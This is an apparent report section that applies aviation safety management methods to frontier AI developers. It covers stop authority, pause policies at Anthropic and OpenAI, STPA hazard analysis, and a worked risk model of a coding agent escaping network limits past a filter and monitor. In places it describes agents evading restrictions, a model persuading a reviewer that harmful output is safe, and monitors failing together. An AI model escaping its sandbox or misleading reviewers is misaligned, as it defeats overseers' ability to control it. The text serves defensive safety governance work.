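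A developer can keep the chief executive accountable and give a separate safety head, with no revenue targets, the power to stop work. Part 5 requires the accountable executive to designate managers who run the SMS and report to the executive regularly, but it doesn't give those managers direct access to the board. A regulator can demand data showing that an airline's SMS meets the rules, whereas an AI developer's safety head may have nobody else to turn to if the chief executive ignores a warning. The safety head should therefore be able to meet the directors without the chief executive present, and only the board should be able to dismiss the safety head.

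Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant development and deployment decisions and reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy. The board receives quarterly updates on reports of noncompliance, and a report about the officer's own conduct goes to at least one director. But the policy does not bar the officer from also holding a commercial role, and it does not protect the officer from dismissal.

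### Who may stop the work, and who may overrule

Part 5 also requires a company to identify which levels of management may accept a safety risk. At an AI developer, those levels should differ between training and release.

An engineer on duty can stop a training run fastest. Stopping a run by mistake wastes some computing time, but delaying a necessary stop could let a model reach systems outside the company. A release decision is rarely needed within minutes, so there is time for someone with more evidence and authority to make it.

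Developers differ in who decides whether to release a model. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together, which seems to let either block a release by withholding approval. But version 3.0 of the company's policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them, and the chief executive would normally have more power. At OpenAI, leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse leadership's decision, according to the Future of Life Institute's comparison of the 2025 frameworks. Meta leaves the decision to a "leadership team" without making clear who belongs to it.

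A board is too slow to run daily operations, but it is well placed to overrule executives. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust. The 2023 forum post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* quotes the company's plan for trustees who are insulated from financial interest in Anthropic and elect a majority of its board. According to the Future of Life Institute, the 2025 policy escalated decisions to the board and the trust before the company moved forward. Under version 3.0, the two executives approve a Risk Report and then promptly share their decision with both bodies. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the risk other companies already create.

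GovAI suggests requiring board approval before a company deploys models above a certain capability level. This would require few resources and make the company more accountable, but it would slow releases a little and need directors who understand the evidence.

A fairly simple rule would combine the advantages of these arrangements. Any one of several people could stop the work, but only the accountable executive could restart it against the safety head's advice, and would have to do so in writing with a copy to the board. Stopping should require fewer approvals than restarting because a mistaken stop usually does less harm.

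Written reasons matter because people remember decisions differently once they know the outcome. The EU's code of practice requires its signatories to record key risk decisions and keep their documentation for at least ten years. A useful record includes the rule, the evidence, the person who decided, anyone who objected and the conditions for restarting.

### Emergency plans and controlled documents

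An emergency response plan under Part 5 must cover who receives emergency authority, what each employee does and how the plan fits with those of other organisations. Suppose an agent in training gets into another company's server on a Saturday night. The plan should let the engineer on duty cut the agent's network access at once. It should also list who preserves the logs, who calls the other company and who tells the authorities, with a deputy for each. The cloud provider needs to know the plan too, since it may control the machines.

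The authority to order a stop is of little use without a quick way to carry it out. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, describes a "Control Room" system that lets OpenAI stop further model output in its research work within 35 seconds of a stop order. OpenAI built the control into its shared infrastructure, so it does not depend on each research team having its own shutdown mechanism.

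The policy and the procedures under it should be controlled documents. Each has an owner, a version number, an approval and an effective date, and in normal use staff can find only the current version. Investigators can then establish which rule applied on the day of an accident. Part 5 also sets retention periods for records, such as at least five years for the results of safety assurance.

A developer should also make clear which of its safety documents governs. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, points out that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California's SB-53. She considers it much less detailed than the Responsible Scaling Policy, so the company's more detailed promises lack legal force.

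### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy matched capability thresholds with required safeguards and implied that the company would pause if it could not put them in place. But from the policy's second version on, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic gave three reasons for removing the pledge in version 3.0. First, the thresholds had proved more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results. Second, US policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth, which made government action less likely. Third, some of the safeguards for later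 thresholds might be impossible for one company alone. The research organisation RAND had judged its highest security level for model weights "currently not possible".

The reasons support Anthropic's wider argument that if a careful developer pauses alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Karnofsky adds that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready by then without a pause that could last years, or a similar slowdown.

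Version 3.0 still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second is when Anthropic's protections are weaker than its competitors', and there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic judges the evidence in both cases, and neither seems likely to arise often in a close race. Version 3.1 states that the company may also pause whenever it sees fit, but this statement does not oblige it to pause.

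Critics replying to Karnofsky's post on the forum LessWrong said the old pledge had turned out to mean very little. One argued that a company has not committed to pausing under a condition if it can change the commitment at any time. Another said that people had relied on the pledge when choosing careers. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, and that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change a great deal. A third commenter complained that the debate had ignored the financial interests of people who defended the change.

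GovAI's writers were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive. They think it is better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to make a pledge it would not keep, but they also expect the change to make the company more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A Risk Report that admits high risk will probably draw less public scrutiny than breaking an explicit pledge would have.

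Anthropic's argument about competition is stronger than its argument about pressure. The pressure arose because the people who judged whether a model had crossed a threshold worked for the company that would bear the cost of a pause. Anthropic could have addressed this without dropping the pause, by giving the judgment to people without a financial stake, such as the trustees.

### What required OpenAI's pauses

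OpenAI stopped work several times in August and September 2026 and then held back a finished model. Under its main written rule, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. The rule does not mention a pause, but a developer without these safeguards has to stop to comply with it.

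| Step | Closest written rule | Whether the rule required the step |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August: a pause in work on Astra that fell short of stricter security | Safeguards during development for Critical models | Arguably; OpenAI had not yet classed Astra as Critical |
| Announced 18 August: a two-week pause in reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, with the largest planned run on hold | The same rule, plus tougher internal security requirements | Only in part; the pause seems to have gone beyond Critical models |
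| After 20 September: an 11-day halt to training and evaluation of the most capable models | No specific published rule is apparent | Probably not |
| GPT-6.1 Astra held back | A safety review before each new stage, described publicly in November | Unclear; OpenAI cites its "safety standards" |

The August pause on Astra had the clearest basis. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the assessment was only preliminary. OpenAI made the formal designation on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), so it had applied the rule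 more than three weeks early as a precaution.

The wider pause depended on standards that OpenAI was still tightening. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that many research workloads remained on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that people could not proceed for "as long as it takes". Work could therefore restart when it met the standard rather than on a date chosen in advance. A pause should end this way, but outsiders could not check the standard.

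The September halt came after a model in training got past its network restrictions. The halt looks more like an emergency response than the application of a threshold. For GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says only that the company holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

OpenAI does not seem to have named who made any of these decisions. Under its framework, leadership would normally decide after advice from the Safety Advisory Group. In November the company wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with that group and overseen by the board's committee, so it is unclear whether either body took part. Glaese and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke publicly about the August changes, but that does not show they decided on them.

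OpenAI deserves some credit for stopping expensive work when its published rules probably did not require it to. No one writing thresholds in 2025 could have anticipated every incident. But a company that pauses voluntarily can also resume whenever it chooses. OpenAI could publish its rule for pausing, who makes the decision, and the conditions for restarting without revealing technical secrets.

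### How a weak policy shows itself

A safety policy usually looks adequate until it becomes burdensome to follow. If its objectives are vague, the company can then choose the less demanding interpretation. In February 2026, OpenAI classed its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend. OpenAI replied that the policy's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods. The company said it had no robust way to measure that ability. Two outside commentators thought the wording was clear, but no independent body could settle the dispute before release.

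Another warning sign is a developer changing a threshold just before it would apply. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the scope of its ASL-3 security standard, and it activated the ASL-3 safeguards the same month. On 10 February 2026, it wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated AI research, though it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not. If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to write a case explaining how it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one.

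Neither change proves bad faith. Anthropic called the first one minor. Before the second, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised when it launched Opus 4.5. Some late changes will also be right, because a company learns most about a threshold when it gets close to it. A policy can allow for this by applying a loosened threshold only to models whose training has not yet started, unless the board approves an exception and publishes its reasons.

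Exceptions to a safety policy are most suspect when the people who grant them benefit from them. Gallagher reports that in August 2025 xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI justified this by saying the rule did not apply to a model made for coding. Its framework also included a provision that the expected benefits of deployment "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark", but did not specify who would weigh them. The exception might have been defensible, but only xAI judged whether it was, and xAI wanted the release.

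## Identifying hazards and controlling risks

Before anyone can accept a risk, somebody has to find it and estimate how large it is. This is the job of safety risk management, and in practice it has six steps:

1. Describe the system.
2. Identify the hazards.
3. Analyse how likely each harm is and how severe it would be.
4. Compare the risk with a tolerable level.
5. Choose controls, and repeat the analysis with the controls in place.
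6. Record the remaining risk and who accepted it.

A hypothetical developer wants its coding agent, a model that works through software tasks on its own, to do a million runs a month with internet access. The figures for this developer are invented.

### Describing the system

The description has to cover much more than the model. A description of the coding agent would list the tools and passwords it can use, the networks it can reach, the software that monitors it and the people who can stop it. It would also cover unintended uses, such as an employee lending the agent an administrator's password to save time.

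Deciding where the system ends is hard. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that one company may build both the model and the product, that customers adapt models for new purposes, and that there is no standard way to list the outside components a system depends on. Hazards are easy to miss where one company's component meets another's. If the coding agent downloads software from a public library and the team leaves that library out of its system description, nobody will consider what happens when an attacker tampers with the library.

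### Finding the hazards

Older industries have structured methods for this step. In a hazard and operability study, a team goes through a process part by part and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "less". For the coding agent, a team might use "more" to ask what happens if a run has more access than its task needs. Failure mode and effects analysis starts from the components and asks how each could fail. Fishbone analysis works backwards from a bad event to its possible causes.

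AI developers seem to identify hazards less systematically. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that their safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but describe no systematic method. Participants in a good workshop can find serious hazards, but it is difficult to check afterwards what they overlooked.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, SaferAI's proposal, asks developers to start with the risks in the published literature. Developers may drop a risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and they must document why. Testers then search for new risks without a fixed list of categories, a process the framework calls open-ended red teaming. For example, they might discover that a model can pick up dangerous knowledge from long documents a user gives it, even though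 the original analysis considered only what the model learned in training.

Past accidents are less useful for identifying hazards in AI than in aviation. Many public databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports, so they contain the events that attracted attention, which may not be the most likely or most severe. *Open Problems* also finds that developers' frameworks focus more on what a model can do and tends to do than on how the company deploys it. The invented coding agent would get the same score on a hacking test with or without an administrator's password, but it could do far more damage with one.

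### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards that arise even when every component works as designed. Engineers have used it in aviation, rail, cars and defence. It treats safety as a control problem. People, teams and software give commands based on feedback and assumptions about the situation, and an accident can happen when a command is wrong for the actual situation.

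The analysis has four stages. Analysts first name the losses that the people concerned will not accept, such as damage to another company's computers. They then name the hazards that could lead to each loss. For the coding agent, one hazard is being active on a network it has no permission to use. Reversing this hazard gives the safety constraint that the agent must not act on such a network.

In the second stage, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram showing which people and systems give commands to which others, and what feedback they get back. For example, the engineer on duty can stop the agent, and the monitoring software sends the engineer alerts.

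In the third stage, analysts identify how each command in the diagram could be unsafe. This table applies STPA's four ways a command can be unsafe to the invented developer's stop order.

| How a command can be unsafe | The engineer's order to stop the agent |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The agent enters another company's network and the engineer lets it continue |
| Giving it causes a hazard | The engineer stops the agent halfway through a security repair and leaves a server exposed |
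| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The engineer stops the agent an hour after the alert |
| It lasts for the wrong time | The engineer lets the agent restart before anyone has closed the route it used |

In the last stage, the analysts ask why each of these things might happen. The engineer might stop the agent an hour late because the alert went to a colleague on holiday, because the screen showed the run as finished, or because company rules required a manager's permission. Each cause needs a different remedy, and only the incorrect screen is a software fault.

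Mylius applied the method to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might send confidential data outside. Mylius took one hazard from a list of 18 and traced four unsafe control actions back to possible causes. Some causes were technical, such as a faulty reset function with no check that the reset had worked. A human cause was that the agent might persuade the person reviewing its work that a harmful result was safe. Others were organisational. The team responsible for safeguards might notice an attempt but delay the shutdown because of commercial pressure to finish the research, and security staff might lack the authority to insist on it.

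The organisational causes are the most useful finding for an SMS. No test of the model would reveal that security staff cannot overrule the head of research. An STPA covers both this weakness and the faulty reset, so the developer can see that a better monitor will not help if nobody is allowed to act on its alerts.

The study is only modest evidence that STPA is better than other methods. The safety case sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so it is not surprising that a second look found more causes. Mylius did not analyse a real company's system or compare the results with those of a team working without STPA, and accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes.

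Developers may also object that the method is slow. Mylius cites a pilot at Google, where two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is little work for a large company, although the pilot dealt with service failures rather than dangerous AI. Mylius suggests that an AI developer start the same way, with one or two people and a single threat.

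Language models could do some of the analysis, because STPA divides it into small tasks that a person can check. But such a tool can also have hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to one, with the language model and the engineer on duty among the controllers. The hazards it identified included an unlogged call to the model, a tampered system description that steered the analysis, and a report emailed with unresolved errors. A developer that uses such a tool should therefore include it in the description of its system.

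### Estimating how often a control would fail

STPA finds ways harm could happen but doesn't estimate how often it would. For that, a developer needs a risk model, which sets out the steps from a hazard to a harm and estimates the likelihood of each step and the severity of the result. Nuclear engineers combine two kinds of diagram to do this. A fault tree works backwards from an accident to its causes, and an event tree works forwards from a first failure to its possible outcomes.

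The hypothetical developer's model has three steps: the agent runs, it attempts something outside its authorised scope, and a barrier fails to stop it. Suppose each run has a 1 in 100,000 chance of such an attempt. A million runs a month would then produce an average of 10 attempts a month, or 120 a year. If the barrier is a network filter that misses 1% of attempts, the developer should expect 1.2 attempts a year to get past it.

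The developer adds a second barrier, a monitor that cuts the agent's connection when it detects an attempt. The monitor also fails 1% of the time. If the monitor and the filter fail independently, both fail in 1 attempt in 10,000, and the expected number of escapes falls to 0.012 a year.

But the filter and the monitor may fail together. They may run on the same server, or an engineer may switch both off for a test and forget to switch them back on. Suppose that 10% of the filter's failures also disable the monitor, and that the monitor still fails in 1% of the rest.

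| Barriers | Calculation | Escapes a year | On average, one every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 120 × 0.01 | 1.2 | 10 months |
| Filter and independent monitor | 120 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.012 | 83 years |
| Filter and monitor with some shared failures | 120 × 0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) | about 0.13 | 8 years |

The shared failures make the result about eleven times worse than it would be if the barriers were independent. Making the monitor fail ten times less often would only reduce the figure from 0.13 to 0.12, while making shared failures ten times rarer would reduce it to about 0.024. So the developer should probably move the monitor to a separate server with a separate owner before trying to improve the monitor's accuracy.

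Touzet and colleagues warn that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to leave out such dependencies. The runs are also not independent of one another, because they all use the same model. A single bad update could therefore produce thousands of attempts in one day, which an annual average would hide.

An escape could mean that the agent read a public web page it had no permission to visit, or that it damaged a hospital's computers. The developer should estimate these outcomes separately, because the number of escapes alone does not show how much harm they would cause.

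### What level of risk is tolerable

Judging whether 0.13 escapes a year is too many requires a limit on how many are acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how other industries have set such limits. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour, or about one such failure in 114,000 years of continuous flight.

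The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between these limits, such schemes usually require the operator to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. This rule prevents a company from stopping work on safety as soon as it has met the upper limit, though critics call it vague.

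No regulator has set such a limit for frontier AI. SaferAI argues in its framework that regulators should set one through a democratic process, since the public bears much of the risk. Until they do, it says developers should set and document their own limits after consulting the public. A developer that releases a model has already accepted some level of risk, but outsiders usually cannot tell how much.

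Suppose the hypothetical developer decides to tolerate 0.05 serious escapes a year, or one every 20 years, and treats every escape as serious until it has better evidence. It would easily meet this limit if its two barriers were independent, but because they share some failures, its escape rate is more than twice the limit.

Many AI developers instead consider marginal risk, the risk that a new model adds to a baseline. The baseline may be human performance, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. *Open Problems* warns that total risk can rise unnoticed when the baseline keeps moving. If five successive releases each add 10% to the risk of the one before, each increase looks small, but the last release is 61% riskier than the starting point. European transport regulation also compares new systems with existing ones, but requires the new ones to add no risk. A developer that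 argues from marginal risk should therefore also report total risk relative to a fixed starting point.

### SaferAI's risk and control indicators

Engineers cannot check daily whether the company is within a limit such as one escape in 20 years. SaferAI's framework therefore translates the limit, which it calls the risk tolerance, into two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of danger, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill. A key control indicator is a measure of how well the safeguards work, such as the number of successful jailbreaks a month.

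Risk indicators and control indicators have paired thresholds. If a risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach the matching one. In the framework's fictional example, if a model solves 60% of the hacking tasks in Cybench, the developer must protect it to a specified security level to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. If the developer cannot reach the control threshold, it must pause development until it can.

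Any two of the three quantities determine the third. The invented developer tolerates 0.05 escapes a year and expects 120 attempts, so its barriers together can let through at most 1 attempt in 2,400. They now let through about 1 in 900. If a new model made twice as many attempts, the limit would fall to 1 in 4,800. Instead of strengthening its barriers, the developer could limit the number of runs. According to SaferAI's framework, a developer facing the most serious risks often has few safeguards to choose from, so the main thing it can adjust is the model's capabilities.

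A risk model is needed to connect a test score to real damage. SaferAI's framework suggests asking a panel of experts which hacking task an AI model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points. A set of such tasks would be a more useful test than an ordinary benchmark because its results would correspond to known levels of real-world risk. The framework acknowledges that nobody can yet establish such connections rigorously.

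Some risk indicators should come from outside the company. If criminals start to use AI in more of their successful attacks, the danger from a model can increase even though the model has not changed. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives developers credit for monitoring such changes where reasonable.

SaferAI's framework also treats the tolerance as one budget for all of a developer's risks. A company that wants to improve its model's coding might allot more of the budget to the risk of cyberattacks, leaving less for its other risks. *Open Problems* finds that developers usually assess each risk separately in their frameworks and leave the total implicit. Ten risks, each just below its own limit, could add up to more than the company meant to accept.

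SaferAI wants developers to do most of this work before the final training run. By then, a developer can build the risk models, set the thresholds and predict from the planned size of the run which thresholds the model will probably cross. Only the measurements and the search for unexpected risks require the model itself. Starting early matters because a safeguard may take months to build and the pressure to release is greatest once a finished model exists.

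### Choosing controls and recording what remains

Safety engineers first try to remove a hazard through design. If they can't, they add guards and protective devices, and they rely on warnings and instructions only for what remains. They prefer this order because guards can break and users can ignore instructions, while a hazard removed by design usually doesn't return.

Suppose 70% of the invented agent's runs do not need the internet. If the developer removes access from these runs, and attempts are spread evenly over all runs, the expected number of escapes falls from 0.13 to about 0.04 a year, which meets the limit without a better filter or monitor. The remaining runs still need both barriers. Telling employees not to lend the agent their passwords would also help, but the developer should not count on everyone obeying.

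The order is harder to apply to the model itself. The closest equivalent to safe design is removing dangerous material from the training data. *Open Problems* cites early evidence that this can keep a model from learning complex scientific subjects but does not reliably remove simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Many other AI safeguards are so new that little evidence shows how they perform in ordinary use. A developer should therefore assume that a new safeguard will fail more often than the developer's own tests suggest.

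Controls can also create hazards. The invented developer's monitor needs to read everything the agent does, so an attacker who takes over the monitor could read it too. The fifth step therefore includes repeating the analysis with the controls in place.

The result goes into a risk register, the company's current list of its risks and what it is doing about them. SaferAI's framework suggests recording an owner for each risk, the level before and after controls, both kinds of indicator with their thresholds, and an action plan. It does not ask for the name of the person who accepted the remaining risk, which an SMS needs. The invented developer's entry might look like this:

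| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The coding agent is active on a network it has no permission to use |
| Owner | The head of agent infrastructure |
| Risk before controls | About 120 attempts a year |
| Controls | No internet for 70% of runs; a network filter; a monitor that cuts the connection |
| Remaining risk | About 0.04 escapes a year, against a limit of 0.05 |
| Least certain assumptions | The rate of attempts; the share of filter failures that also disable the monitor |
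| Next action | Move the monitor to a separate server by the end of the quarter |
| Review at once if | Attempts per run rise by a quarter, or both barriers fail together in a drill |
| Accepted by | The accountable executive, for six months |

The owner and the person who accepts the risk should usually be different people, because the head of agent infrastructure knows the most about the controls but also wants the agent to run. The time limit also matters, because an acceptance without one can outlast the conditions that justified it.

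### Whether anyone can estimate these probabilities

Koessler and colleagues favour risk thresholds, but consider the lack of reliable risk estimates the strongest argument against them. There are few past incidents to count, and experts have a poor understanding of why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about the people who might misuse them. Rare disasters and unforeseen risks are difficult to estimate in any industry.

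Inaccurate numbers can also do harm. A figure with two decimal places looks like a measurement even if it is a guess, and a company that must stay below a limit has a reason to guess low. In the hypothetical example, the developer would know only about the attempts it detected. If the true rate were ten times its estimate, the agent would escape about 0.4 times a year, eight times the limit.

Developers can handle uncertain estimates by using ranges. If the rate of attempts could be ten times higher or lower than the estimate, the developer should report between 0.004 and 0.4 escapes a year and base its decision on the upper end. It would then have to add controls, reduce the number of runs or find out more about the rate. The EU's code of practice accepts ranges and verbal ratings such as "moderate". It also requires a safety margin to allow for errors in the assessment and the chance that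 someone gets around the safeguards. *Open Problems* finds that developers often leave this margin out.

A developer can also compare controls when it has little idea of the total risk. For example, if escape attempts are spread evenly across runs, cutting off internet access for 70% of runs removes 70% of the expected escapes, whether the agent makes 12 attempts a year or 1,200.

When developers have no data on how often an event happens, they can use a structured process to collect estimates from experts. Touzet and colleagues recommend checking how accurate the experts' estimates are and reporting the uncertainty openly. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step of an attack to separate assessors, which makes it harder for any one of them to steer the overall risk estimate. Researchers have built quantified models of nine cybersecurity risks, which shows that this kind of estimation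 is feasible but not that the estimates are right. Estimates for events that have never happened can't be checked directly.

Koessler and colleagues would therefore rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. A developer would choose a tolerable level of risk, use risk models to judge which capabilities would exceed it, and then base most decisions on whether a model has those capabilities. Tests of capability are much less uncertain than estimates of harm. But the developer still has to estimate harm to decide where to set the threshold. Anthropic's experience testing for biological knowledge shows that test results can be ambiguous even when the threshold is fixed in advance.

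Mylius argues that expert judgment without numerical probabilities may suit AI best where data is sparse and the possible harm is severe. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine estimated probabilities with fixed requirements for events they consider unacceptable. The researchers want the same for AI, although the models are opaque, which makes their behaviour hard to guarantee. Guarantees about a model's surroundings are easier to make. Even without knowing how the model works, a developer can ensure that an agent never receives an administrator's password.

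The objection is therefore much stronger for attacks that have never happened than for events a developer can count. With a million runs a month, the invented developer could soon replace its guess about attempts with a count, at least of those it detects. Where there have been no attacks to count, fixed rules and an STPA are a better basis for a decision, and a numerical estimate is useful mainly for deciding which control to strengthen first.

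## Checking from inside that the controls work

The hypothetical developer's risk register allows for about 0.04 escapes a year. That figure holds only while the filter is on, the monitor works and somebody answers its alerts. Any of these can change soon after the accountable executive signs off. Safety assurance is the component of an SMS that keeps checking whether the controls work. Its three elements are performance monitoring, management of change and continuous improvement.

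Aviation companies in Kenya are legally required to verify their safety performance and validate the effectiveness of their controls, according to the Kenya Civil Aviation Authority's *Safety Performance Management* (2023). An AI developer could apply both checks to its network filter, which can pass either one and fail the other. It would verify the filter by checking that it was on during every run it should cover, and validate it by sending test attempts through it and counting how many got past.

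### Counting precursors

Suppose the developer tracked only escapes. At a rate of 0.04 escapes a year, it would have a 96% chance of seeing none in the first year. At ten times that rate, the chance would still be 67%. A year without escapes therefore barely distinguishes a company that meets its limit of 0.05 from one with a rate eight times that limit. ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018) advises that an indicator that always shows the same value, such as zero, probably won't help senior managers make decisions, and that the company should consider changing or dropping it.

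Failed attempts are much more common. Now that 70% of runs have no internet access, the rest should produce about 36 attempts a year, or three a month. If the rate rose tenfold, staff would see about 30 a month and notice the increase within weeks. These attempts are precursors, meaning events or conditions that could lead to an accident but usually don't. ICAO's list of generic indicators includes events in which an accident nearly occurred.

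Precursors are useful only if they share causes with the accident the company fears. Fewer attempts to reach forbidden websites would be weak evidence of whether a model could help someone make a weapon. A developer therefore needs several safety performance indicators and an understanding of how each could be misleading. The indicators below are examples.

| Indicator | What a bad trend could mean | How the number could mislead |
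|---|---|---|
| Attempts to act outside scope, per 100,000 runs | A new version of the model behaves worse | It also falls when the monitor misses more attempts |
| Share of runs with the monitor on | Teams are working around the monitor | It leaves out runs that nobody registered |
| Share of alerts that nobody reviewed within an hour | Too few people are on duty | Staff may close alerts without reading them |
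| Days from an event to its discovery | Logs are incomplete or unread | It leaves out events that nobody has discovered |
| Safety fixes past their due date | Product work is taking priority | Managers may keep extending the dates |

ICAO advises companies to choose indicators that are useful rather than just easy to measure, and to think about what behaviour a target would encourage. If managers' bonuses depended on prompt review of alerts, the share of late reviews would probably fall even if no one read the alerts more carefully.

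### Alert levels

A target is the level a company wants to reach, and a trigger, or alert level, is the level at which it has to investigate. In one of ICAO's examples, an organisation wants to cut runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway, from 100 per million movements in 2018 to 50 by 2022. It meets its target for 2019 but misses the one for 2020, and the rate passes the trigger in two consecutive periods. Managers therefore know two years before the final deadline that they have to act.

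A company can set triggers from the indicator's own history. It calculates the mean for the preceding period and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the values spread around the mean. To get the standard deviation, it squares each value's difference from the mean, averages the squares and takes the square root. In ICAO's *Alert levels calculation*, yearly rates of 3.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 2.5 have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The alert lines for the next year are one, two and three standard deviations above the mean, at 3.5, 4 and 4.5.

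The invented developer applies this to the percentage of alerts that nobody reviewed within an hour. Last year the figure was 3% in six months and 5% in the other six, so the mean is 4.0 and the standard deviation is 1.0. The last column below shows how often each pattern would occur by chance if nothing had changed, assuming the monthly figures are independent and follow a bell curve.

| Alert line | Value | Pattern that raises an alert | Chance of the pattern at any given time |
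|---|---|---|---|
| Mean plus 1 standard deviation | 5.0 | Three months in a row above the line | 1 in 250 |
| Mean plus 2 standard deviations | 6.0 | Two months in a row above the line | 1 in 1,900 |
| Mean plus 3 standard deviations | 7.0 | One month above the line | 1 in 740 |

This year the figure is 5.4 in March, 5.6 in April and 5.3 in May. No month exceeds 6, but all three are above 5, so the May figure triggers an alert. A manager who looked at each month separately would have seen three slightly bad months and probably done nothing.

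The rule about consecutive months comes from ICAO's earlier guidance. ICAO entirely replaced the 2013 edition of its manual in 2018, and the new edition's discussion of triggers does not include the rule. The new edition describes the standard deviation as "one method" and says companies may need to act when the trend goes more than one or two standard deviations above the mean. Annex 19 does not require a trigger for every indicator. An AI developer that adopts the rule is following a sensible convention that ICAO does not require.

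The three patterns together would give a false alarm on any one indicator about once in 15 years, so a developer with 40 indicators should expect two or three a year. That seems tolerable, since an alert only starts an inquiry. A worse problem is that the alert lines are calculated from past results. If late reviews averaged 5.4% for a whole year with the same spread, the next year's first alert line would be 6.4%, and the decline would count as normal. A fixed target alongside the moving lines prevents this.

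ICAO adds that triggers work best for purely technical systems with plenty of data, such as aircraft engines, and are less reliable where people are part of the process. Even aviation authorities struggle to quantify safety. ICAO's member states had trouble establishing an "acceptable level of safety performance", and ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) replaces that provision with more basic ones. AI developers also have a short history for each model, because they release major models about every 110 days, according to figures cited in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025). A year of data would cover about three models, so the developer should recalculate the triggers for each new model and watch it more closely until there is enough data.

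Some events, such as an agent getting out of its test environment, are serious enough that a single case should raise an alert, regardless of these calculations.

### Reviewing changes before they take effect

An indicator reveals a problem only after it has begun. Management of change can prevent the problem, because it requires a risk review before the change happens. At an AI developer, at least these changes should trigger one:

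| Change | What the review should settle |
|---|---|
| Staff start using a new checkpoint, a saved version of a model in training | Whether earlier test results still apply and the monitor works on this version |
| An agent gets a new tool, such as email | What it could now damage, and who can withdraw the tool |
| An agent gets internet access | Which sites it may reach, and who watches the traffic |
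| Internal use widens from a few researchers to the whole company | Whether there are enough people to review the extra alerts |
| A team weakens a safeguard, even for a test | What replaces the safeguard, and when it comes back |
| The company reorganises or hires rapidly | Who now owns each risk control |

The last row is easy to forget because nothing about the model has changed. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Anthropic, which doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025. Growth like this creates new teams and reporting lines, which can break a control that depended on one person knowing whom to call.

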